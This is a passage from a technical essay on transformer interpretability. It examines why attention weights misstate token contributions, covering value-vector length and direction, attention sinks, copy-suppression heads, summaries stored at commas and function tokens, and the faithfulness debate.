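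A projected value does not depend on the query. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a token that gets the same weight from several positions adds the same vector to each. In models with a single attention layer, this causes a recurring kind of error. For example, a head might make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely by attending from "in" and "at" back to an earlier "keep". The projected value of "keep" then has to favour both "mind" and "bay", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

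### The same weights with different values

The earlier example with three keys gave weights of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05. Suppose the three values are now (0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and that $W_O$ leaves lengths and angles unchanged, so we can calculate with the values directly. The output is the sum of the weighted values, about (0.450, 0.045).

We calculate each token's share of this output by taking the dot product of its weighted value with the output and dividing by the output's squared length, 0.205. For the first token, this gives 0.077 × 0.450 / 0.205, or about 0.17.

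| Attention weight | Value | Weight times value | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | (0.1, 0) | (0.077, 0) | 17% |
| 0.19 | (2, 0) | (0.373, 0) | 82% |
| 0.05 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.045) | 1% |

The first token is by far the best match for the query, but the second has a value vector 20 times as long and supplies most of the output.

### The first correction: length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed the first systematic correction, which was to measure the length of each weighted projected value, $\alpha_{ij} \lVert W_{OV}\,x_j \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. In the example, these lengths are 0.077, 0.373 and 0.045, so the second token contributes most by this measure.

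Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very high weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages, yet changing the marker's weights hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this using 992 Wikipedia extracts, in which the marker's projected value vector tended to be shorter when its weight was higher (rank correlation −0.69), so the high weight and short vector largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

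The length of a word's projected value also tracked the word's rarity more closely than attention weight did. With markers and punctuation excluded, the rank correlation with rarity was 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight.

They then trained a transformer to translate from German to English, since translation was where Bahdanau and colleagues had first read attention weights as evidence of which words belong together. They matched each English word with the German word that had the highest weight, or alternatively the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with lengths. Two programs built for aligning words had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. The transformer's error rates are for the English word it had just received as input. For the word it was about to produce, they rose to 47.7 percent with weights and 41.4 percent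 with lengths.

Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If two long vectors of equal length and weight point in opposite directions, each looks important, but they cancel out.

### Length and direction together

The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone take direction into account as well. They are the shares from the example, written for any head. With $\tilde v_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ for the projected value, the definition is

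$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

A token's contribution is the product of its attention weight, the length of its projected value divided by the length of the output, and the cosine of the angle between those two vectors. For the second token in the example, these are 0.187, 4.42 and 0.995, so its contribution is 0.82. The contributions always sum to 1, because the weighted vectors add up to $o_i$ and the dot product of $o_i$ with itself is $\lVert o_i \rVert^2$.

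Unlike attention weights, contributions can be negative. If we change the first value from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0), the output shrinks to about (0.297, 0.045), and the three contributions become −0.25, 1.23 and 0.02. The token with 77 percent of the attention now works against the output. (Since a contribution can also exceed 1, "share" is only a loose description.)

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version for a whole layer, in which $o_i$ is the sum of all the heads' outputs and the contributions sum to 1 across all heads and positions. In this version, a high attention weight means only a small contribution if the head adds little to the layer's output.

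The table shows how well the attention weight and the other factors account for contributions in Llama 3.1-8B. A value of 1 would mean that the factors, multiplied together, explain all the variation in contributions, which is true by definition when all three are included.

| Factors | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Attention weight and length | 0.16 | 0.58 |
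| Attention weight and direction | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Length and direction | 0.73 | 0.02 |

For ordinary tokens, the attention weight is the most informative single factor, but it explains less than half the variation in how much they contribute. For the first token, usually an attention sink, it explains almost none. That token got 71 percent of the attention on average but contributed only 14 percent of the output. The paper lists the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the first token got 63 percent of the attention and contributed 24 percent of the output.

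### Deleting the tokens that seem to matter

If a measure of contribution is good, removing the tokens it scores highest should harm the model's predictions a lot, and removing those it scores lowest should harm them little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token in each head by its average contribution to all later positions, set the projected values of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, and measured the change in perplexity.

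They compared four measures, which ranked as follows on school mathematics problems, from best to worst:

1. the contribution weight, ignoring its sign
2. the attention weight times the length of the projected value, divided by the length of the layer's output
3. the attention weight times the length of the projected value
4. the attention weight alone

Contribution weights came first in all four models, whatever fraction of tokens the researchers deleted. Adding direction helped most, while dividing by the length of the output made little difference. The order was much the same on educational web text. When the researchers ranked tokens across all layers instead of within each layer, the results became less stable and the advantage of contribution weights narrowed.

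Llama 3.1-8B was also tested on knowledge and reading comprehension, with benchmarks including MMLU, BoolQ and Winogrande, after the lowest-scoring tokens were deleted. When tokens were scored by contribution weights, a larger fraction could be deleted before accuracy fell.

These rankings apply only to ordinary tokens, because the main tests protected attention sinks from deletion. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected every token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the beginning marker's vector, arguing that sinks have no meaning and would distort the comparison. Without this protection, the models collapsed immediately when the tokens with the highest attention weights were deleted, but declined more gradually when those with the highest contribution weights were deleted. They interpret the collapse as evidence that attention weights overrate sinks. But the test favors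 measures that rank indispensable tokens highest, so by that standard attention weights did better here.

The scores can also be too low for tokens that matter. Qwen3-8B relies on several sinks, and most of the measures gave them low scores, but deleting them early damaged the model.

The collapse may have more to do with how sinks form than with what they contribute. Sun and colleagues found that the first token becomes a sink because early attention layers repeatedly transform its vector. Setting its projected values to zero in those layers could prevent the sink from forming, which would change the attention weights in every later layer.

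### Do sinks suppress information?

The usual view is that a sink adds nothing to a head's output because its value vector is close to zero. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) attributes the small value vector to the value matrix, which maps the sink's vector to nearly zero. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, researchers have confirmed the predicted small values in several kinds of model, but how these values shrink during training remains unclear.

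Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks contribute actively to a head's output. In Llama 3.1-8B, the projected value of the first token (the sink) had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens had an average cosine of about +0.2 with one another. The sink therefore tends to oppose the direction the other tokens share. They suggest that this cancels the noise that many small weights on irrelevant tokens would otherwise add in that direction.

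If the sink opposes the other tokens, a head's output should be smallest when the sink gets most of the weight but not all of it. Suppose the other tokens' values average (1, 0) and the sink's value is (−0.25, 0). With 80 percent of the weight on the sink, the two parts cancel exactly:

$$0.8 \times (-0.25) + 0.2 \times 1 = 0$$

With all the weight on the sink, the output is (−0.25, 0), which is short but not zero. In real heads the vectors aren't exactly opposite, so they only partly cancel, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone still found the shortest outputs at sink weights below 1.

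They then gradually shrank the first token's values to zero in the layers with a sink. Perplexity rose steadily, but it should hardly have risen if the sink were only a place to put unused attention. This is good evidence that the sink's small contribution affects the model's predictions. It is weaker evidence for noise cancellation, because later layers may have adapted during training to a nearly constant vector from the sink, and removing that vector would then raise perplexity whatever its direction.

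Both views may be right about different sinks. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that only some sinks are "computationally active", meaning that their value vectors are long enough to affect the output at many positions. In either case, a high attention weight on a sink is a poor estimate of how much the sink adds to the output.

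### Attending to a word to make it less likely

A token can contribute heavily to a layer's output without affecting the prediction, because later layers may not use what the head adds or may cancel it. Even if the contribution reaches the end of the network, it can make a word less likely. A contribution weight doesn't measure these later effects, because its sign only indicates whether the token's contribution points broadly along or against the output of its own layer.

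When a head attends to a token, its OV matrix can just as easily lower the probability of that token or related ones as raise it. People who read attention charts usually assume that attention raises the probability, and this is often correct. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their single-layer models mainly copied, meaning that attention to a token raised the probability of the same token coming next.

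McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, analysed a head in GPT-2 small that does so. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, here "love".
2. The head's query reflects this prediction and matches the key of the earlier "love", so "love" gets a high weight.
3. The OV matrix turns the value of "love" into a vector that lowers the logit of "love", the score from which the model's final softmax computes that word's probability. "War" becomes more likely as a result.

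Both matrices support this account. For 95.7 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary, a query built from the prediction of a token gave its highest score to that token's key. Tokens matched themselves much less reliably when the researchers built the query from the current token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the OV matrix lowered most when the head attended to that token.

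McDougall and colleagues then kept the head's output only for attended words that the model strongly predicted, and only the part that lowered those words' own logits. This part reproduced 76.9 percent of the head's effect on GPT-2's predictions for ordinary web text. They did not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

The search analogy describes the matching step well. The query is for the word the model is about to predict, and the key comes from that same word, so the match is about as close as it can be. But the head's output makes "love" less likely, despite the high attention weight.

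You can't tell this head from one that copies by looking at attention weights. In one test sentence, John and Mary go to a store and the text breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small predicts "John". Several heads attend to "John" and raise its logit. The suppression head also attends to "John" but lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the prediction. When the researchers disabled the three main copying heads, the suppression head and a similar one had less to suppress, which accounted for 39 percent of the later heads' compensation.

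### Suppression in newer models

McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models, which researchers use to study training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that copy suppression heads emerge during training in Pythia models of various sizes. These heads help with sentences like the one about John and Mary because they mainly lower the model's score for the name that occurs twice, which is the wrong answer.

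*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides the most detailed later evidence, using sentences of the same kind. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the correct answer is "Mary". In the fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia, one head gave 93 percent of its attention from the final position to the second "John" and lowered the logit of "John". Replacing this head's output with an average reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" from 3.79 to 1.13 logits.

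Early in training, the same model favored the repeated name and was correct in only 32 percent of sentences. At that stage, the head gave the repeated name less than 1 percent of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's fully trained matrices into this early version and changed nothing else, which raised its accuracy to 69 percent. The same kind of copying worked in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

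Attention suppresses words in larger models too, although researchers have worked out the mechanism in less detail. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the models first raised the logits of all three answers. In the last layers, attention to the answers already given lowered their logits, and the feed-forward networks strengthened the effect. The analysis covers whole attention layers, so it does not identify individual suppression heads.

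Studies of negation, in which a "not" makes the obvious answer wrong, have found similar effects. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that the outputs of middle attention layers suppressed words related to the negated answer in over 30 percent of examples. For example, when the negated answer was "Europe", they suppressed "european" and "Europeans". But these layers promoted the alternative answer more often than they suppressed the negated one.

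*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested individual heads in Google's Gemma 3-12B. For one head, the researchers changed only the part of its output that came from the answer's own tokens, restoring it to its value without the negation. This made the original answer about 14 percent more likely, so under negation the head's attention to these tokens had been making the answer less likely. Restoring the complete outputs of five selected heads undid 21 percent of the negation's effect on the model's preference between the two answers, compared with 2 percent for randomly chosen heads. In the smaller Gemma 3-4B, the figures were 30 and 12 percent.

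## What a token position holds besides its own word

The fourth step of the argument, that a position stands for the word written there, holds only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the vectors a head compares also contain information from other words.

### How other words get into a position

Let $x_j^{(0)}$ be the vector at position $j$ before the first layer. If we leave out the rescaling, the first layer's attention heads $h$ turn it into

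$$x_j^{(1)} = x_j^{(0)} + \sum_h \sum_r \alpha_{jr}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, x_r^{(0)}$$

The feed-forward network then transforms this mixture, and the next layer computes its keys and values from the result. The key at position $j$ therefore depends on every word that position $j$ attended to. Each later layer repeats the mixing on the previous layer's output.

Suppose a text begins "John hates parties," and later includes a question about how John feels about an invitation. Each vector has two numbers, one for sentiment and one that marks commas. "Hates" starts as (−2, 0) and the comma as (0, 1). An early head that copies only sentiment puts 0.6 of the comma's attention on "hates" and 0.4 on the comma itself, so the comma's vector becomes (−1.2, 1). At the final position, which has no sentiment of its own, a later head puts 0.9 of its attention on the comma and 0.1 on the final position itself,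 so it adds 0.9 × (−1.2) = −1.08 to that position's sentiment. A chart of this later head shows 90 percent of the attention on the comma and none on "hates", although all of the sentiment comes from "hates".

### How much of the word remains

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a dozen papers, including the one by Vaswani and colleagues, had assumed without checking that attention between positions is attention between words. They tested this assumption in BERT with 408 short texts.

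They first asked whether the original token is still recoverable. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the vectors at that layer back to the original token vectors, then picked the closest token in the same text. Even in the last layer, this identified 93 percent of tokens correctly.

Then they measured how strongly the vector at a position reacts to small changes in each input token. They divided the reaction to each token by the sum of the reactions to all of them, which gives every token a share:

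| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token had a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The two results are compatible because the texts averaged 58 tokens, and a small trace is enough to tell one token from 57 others. The shares are a better guide to what a head can use at a position, although they measure sensitivity to small changes, not the amount of meaning.

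Being able to recover a word from the vector at a position is weak evidence that the position stands for that word. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in models that generate text, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors. It also presents a method that rebuilds the exact prompt from left to right by trying tokens at each position until the computed vector matches the real one. In principle, the vector at a comma therefore identifies every word before it. If being recoverable were enough, the comma's position would stand for all of those words.

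### Following the weights back to the words

If positions hold mixtures, one remedy is to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this, called attention rollout. Let $\bar\alpha^{(l)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and $I$ the identity matrix. Then

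$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\alpha^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde A^{(l-1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each vector forward at its own position. Multiplying the tables together multiplies the weights along each path from a word to a later position, then adds up the products for all the paths.

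In the example with John, let each layer have one head, and let the final position attend only to itself in the first layer. In the first layer, the comma's row gives 0.3 to "hates" and 0.7 to the comma. In the second, the final position's row gives 0.45 to the comma and 0.55 to itself. Rollout therefore credits "hates" with 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 and the comma with 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315. This improves on the raw weight of 0 for "hates", but the comma still gets more than twice as much credit despite contributing no sentiment.

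The error comes from the method's assumptions. Rollout assumes that information mixes in exact proportion to the attention weights, so it ignores differences between the value vectors. It also assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally and that the feed-forward networks don't change the proportions. Averaging over heads dilutes any link that only one head makes. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions.

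They tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one token at a time in 2,000 sentences and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. They used rank correlation to compare these effects with the attention weights. They also tested attention flow, a related method that treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from each word.

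| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights were a good guide in the first layer and nearly useless in the next three. We would expect this if positions stop representing their own words, though the correlations varied widely between sentences. Rollout's success did not carry over to a larger model trained to judge movie reviews. In that model's last layer, rollout had a correlation of only 0.13 with another measure of importance, based on sensitivity to small changes, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

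*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema never compared their scores with judgments of relevance made independently of the model. Such a comparison would show whether the method highlights the words that people consider relevant, but blanking out words in the model's input tests more directly which words the model relied on. Abnar and Zuidema themselves raise a bigger problem for current language models. Rollout favours the first words of a text when a mask hides later positions, so they recommend correcting for this.

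### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found commas that work like the one in the example in Pythia-2.8b, a trained model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave the model stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the text stops after "John feels very", where the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Several heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's taste in parties, and less to the phrase itself.

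To find out what the commas contributed, the researchers replaced values in one story with values from a story in which the feelings were reversed. They kept all attention weights fixed, because otherwise the model could have attended less to the altered positions. They then measured how much the model's preference for the correct word shrank:

| Values replaced | Change in the preference |
|---|---|
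| Whole phrases, including commas | −75% |
| Words before the commas only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as all the words before them. In a version with full stops, the summary mattered more when the question was further from the phrases. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words when the question followed soon after the phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase.

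The researchers also tested real movie reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. When they removed the direction that represents sentiment from the vectors at every position, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent, nearly half as large a drop, although many of those commas did not follow an opinion.

Content words can hold summaries too. In the party stories, heads also wrote sentiment to the second mention of John's name. GPT-2 small stored its summary of a short review at the word "movie" in the last sentence. Tigges and colleagues call punctuation only a partial bottleneck because other heads still read the opinion words directly.

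Not every model uses punctuation this way. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. In each layer, they set either the vectors at full stops and question marks to zero, or all the others. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and none of a Gemma model's layers.

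The question marks make these counts hard to interpret. In the paper's sample prompt, the question mark is the last token, where the model has to gather the information for its answer anyway. Chauhan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by replacing only the vector at the first full stop. For example, they replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben was purple. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that followed the new sentence was about 20 percent for most layers but about 60 percent in layer 4. The share also peaked in layer 4 for GPT-2, while Gemma's answers hardly changed. So whether a full stop summarises its sentence seems to depend on the model and the layer.

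### Zambia at the word "a"

The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that singles out foreign cities also attended, with a weight of 0.87, from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Nothing about the word "a" explains why. Luger and colleagues found the explanation by looking at the features at both positions.

The text was about a trip to Zambia. The feature pair that raised the score most was Ivory Coast in the query and Zambia in the key. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to this name and written Zambia features at the position of "a". The later head could then match Ivory Coast with a different country, much as it matches France with a city outside France.

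The researchers tested this by changing the country in the text. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with the Zambian capital, Lusaka, reduced it to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

These replacements are good evidence that the head responds to whether the country fits the rest of the text, since the article never changed. But the explanation is incomplete, because if any country other than Zambia were enough, the median should have been much closer to 0.87. Something about Ivory Coast in particular must have contributed. The researchers did not remove the Zambia features at "a" to see whether the attention would disappear. Their account of that side of the match is based on splitting up the score and tracing the earlier head's output.

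### The function token hypothesis

Function tokens, such as a comma or "a", have little meaning of their own. In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose the function token hypothesis that these tokens activate the most useful features from the preceding text and so direct the prediction of the next token. Training would encourage this because a content word often follows a function token. The word "of" alone gives little indication of what comes next, so a model needs information from further back to continue from it.

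For simplicity, they defined function tokens as the 122 most frequent tokens, which make up 40 percent of a large text collection. They then ran about five million tokens of text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and recorded which of roughly a million features were active at each token. In a middle layer, the ten most frequent tokens activated 76 percent of the features that were active anywhere in the text, and the full stop alone activated 51 percent.

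The figures are less impressive than they look because they count every feature that was active at a token at least once. A full stop occurs in far more contexts than a word like "Tokyo", so any given feature has many more chances to be active there. A fair comparison would use the same number of occurrences of each token.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual prompts. In one, they asked the model to answer in Chinese what the capital of Russia is. A feature for speaking Chinese first became active at "Chinese" and one for Russia at "Russia", and both became active again at later function tokens, including a line break. In another prompt, they asked where Mount Fuji is and added features at the final line break. Adding the Russia feature changed the answer from "Japan" to "Russia", and adding the feature for speaking Chinese produced "Japan" in Chinese. This shows that a line break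 can carry such information, but not that function tokens are special. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final position, so adding a strong feature there would probably change the answer whatever the token was.

*LLM-Microscope*, by Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), provides better evidence because it compares single positions. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at one position. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) fits this pattern. It reports a test that classified documents using the average vector of either their function words or their content words. Accuracy rose more steeply across the layers for function words, until the two accuracies were almost equal.

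Deleting function words from prompts gives less clear results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0 to 36.5 percent without common function words, but only to 41.5 percent without articles. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing "the" made almost no difference while removing "a" hurt performance, and speculates that models use such positions to store intermediate results. But deleting a word also removes its grammatical information, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model had stored anything at its position.

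### Raising attention to function tokens

If function tokens hold useful summaries, a model might do better by attending to them more. Dangal and Shakya tested this idea in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), using GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They suspected that function tokens form a relay chain, each preserving context over a limited distance.

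Their first intervention replaced function tokens with line breaks. They chose a content word as the target and replaced all the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a certain distance before it. As a control, they replaced equally many random content words. The target became less likely on average in all three models they tested this way, but only OPT-1.3B clearly depended on function tokens in particular. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions lowered the target's probability more than the control did at 16 of 21 distances. The probability fell by 0.064 when they replaced prepositions within 5 tokens and by about 0.095 within 60. Prepositions had a larger effect than the control at 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2 and at none in the smaller Llama model. Repeated runs gave estimates that differed by up to a factor of two. A line break is also a questionable substitute, since it can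 hold context itself.

Next they inserted commas between neighbouring content words, a rough way to find clause boundaries. In GPT-2, this did less harm than inserting random content words at random places. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the target's probability by 0.007, and the random words lowered it by 0.029. In the larger Llama model, the commas seemed to help. At a distance of 50 tokens, the target rose 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 280 places after random insertions. Commas at boundaries also worked better than commas at regular intervals. The random words differed from the commas in both kind and place, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the comma from that of the boundary.

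The main experiment changed the attention weights. Dangal and Shakya added the same constant to the attention score of every function token, in every head and layer. With a constant of 2, the average weight on function tokens five places back rose by 16 to 24 percent (in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131). The results were disappointing for the relay chain:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of more attention to function tokens |
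|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | no significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | harm of up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | gains of up to 2.8 points at short distances, losses of up to 1.5 at longer ones, about zero overall |

They conclude that function tokens contribute through what their hidden states (the vectors at their positions) compute, not through the attention they receive. The first claim agrees with the evidence on commas, but the second can't be literally true, because the vector at a comma can affect later positions only through attention. If every later position gave the comma zero weight, its summary would be lost.

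The null result has other explanations. Adding the same constant to every function token leaves the ratio between any two of their weights unchanged. If a model relies on the comma after "John hates parties", the change raises that comma's weight by the same factor as the weight of every "the" in the text, and it takes attention away from content words. Performance would then probably improve in some places and worsen in others, as it did in OPT-1.3B. Training may also have brought the weights close to a useful level, so that increasing them further would not help. Reducing them could still do serious damage, but the experiment did not test this.

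Dangal and Shakya argue that an inserted comma helps because it creates a new vector, whereas extra attention only goes to vectors that are already fixed. But they changed the attention scores in every layer, which also changes what each function token collects in early layers and holds in later ones. Their intervention therefore can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the contents.

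The paper also does not make clear what the percentage points measure. It reports the effects as changes in "degradation", which it defines only as the decline of attention weights with distance. If the main experiment used that definition, both of its measurements were of attention, and it did not measure predictions.

A final experiment tested whether models whose attention declines more with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four made-up names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the correct one above the other three. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5 percent. Attention declines more steeply in the Llama model, so its lower score is what the decline would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say the opposite. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention is lower. This supports Dangal and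 Shakya's view, but only weakly, because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

The paper reports several other limits. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and both Llama models had only two seeds in the main experiment. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of improvement matters most for the relay chain, attention sinks could have absorbed the change.

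### Where the word is still a good guide

In later layers, the position at "because" in the sentence about the chicken and the road may hold a summary of "The chicken didn't cross the road", so it may receive substantial attention even though the search analogy implies it should get almost none. A high weight on "because" could mean that the model relied on the chicken. The opening "The" can't hold such a summary, because in a model that generates text, the first position never collects anything from the rest of the sentence.

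In early layers, we can expect a position to stand for its own word more than for any other. In BERT, a position's own token had the largest share through the first three layers, although its median share was already below a third after the first. Luger and colleagues likewise find attention patterns easier to read in early heads than in middle ones, but early heads are also the furthest from the prediction.

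In later layers, it is reasonable to expect a head to attend to positions whose contents fit its query, but researchers have to intervene on the model to establish what those contents are. For example, they can show that a comma holds sentiment by replacing the values there with those from a story with opposite feelings. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" and showed that the heads depended on information that had come from "Aunt". To link such information to particular words, researchers also have to trace it back, as they did from "a" to "chikumbuso", or change the earlier words and see whether the position's contents change.

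## What it takes for attention weights to explain a prediction

The argument's fifth step is that whatever enters a head's output matters for the prediction. This is a causal claim, and attention weights alone can't show whether it's true. An experiment can't either until we decide what it means for a word to explain a prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions, partly because they meant different things by "explain".

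### What "explain" can mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this program because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

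Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't test its faithfulness. Bahdanau and colleagues' grids lined up French words with their English translations, which made the weights plausible but didn't show that the network had relied on those words.

Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness are easier to tell apart in a simple program. Suppose a program calls a film review negative if it contains "dull" or "clumsy", and it gets the review "The plot is dull and the acting is clumsy." The word "dull" is sufficient for the verdict, because a review with only that word would also count as negative. It isn't necessary, because without it the program would still find "clumsy". It isn't a unique explanation either, because "clumsy" would explain the verdict equally well. A word can also be necessary without being sufficient. In "The film is not good", removing "not" reverses the meaning,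 but "not" alone doesn't make a review negative.

Now suppose the program reads from left to right and stops at the first match. The faithful explanation of its verdict is "dull", even though the program would have reached the same verdict without that word by matching another. So an experiment can show that a word was unnecessary, or that another explanation was available, without showing that the original explanation was unfaithful.

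Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Comparing attention weights with other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and very different weights should produce different predictions. Neither was consistently true in their experiments.

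The experiments covered text classification, questions about short texts, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which read the text in both directions and built a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then combined these vectors, and for a yes-or-no task the prediction was

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

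where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. All information from the text had to pass through this one weighted sum. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, a model that classifies a single text has either no query or one learned query for all texts, so these weights had little to do with a search by one word for another.

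Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.37 means the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs.

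| Task | LSTM: gradients | LSTM: leave-one-out | No context: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

(Ranges give the averages for the two classes.)

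Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is a gold standard and that the order of many unimportant words adds noise to $\tau$. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures agreed with each other better than attention did with either on nearly every task.

The last column suggests why the LSTM's correlations are low. It comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately, so each vector contains information about its own word only, and attention agreed with the gradients much better there. In the LSTM, every vector could contain information from the whole text, which is the same problem that undermines the argument's fourth step. The low correlations are therefore good evidence against reading attention weights as the importance of words, but weaker evidence that the attended vectors didn't matter.

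### Different weights, same prediction

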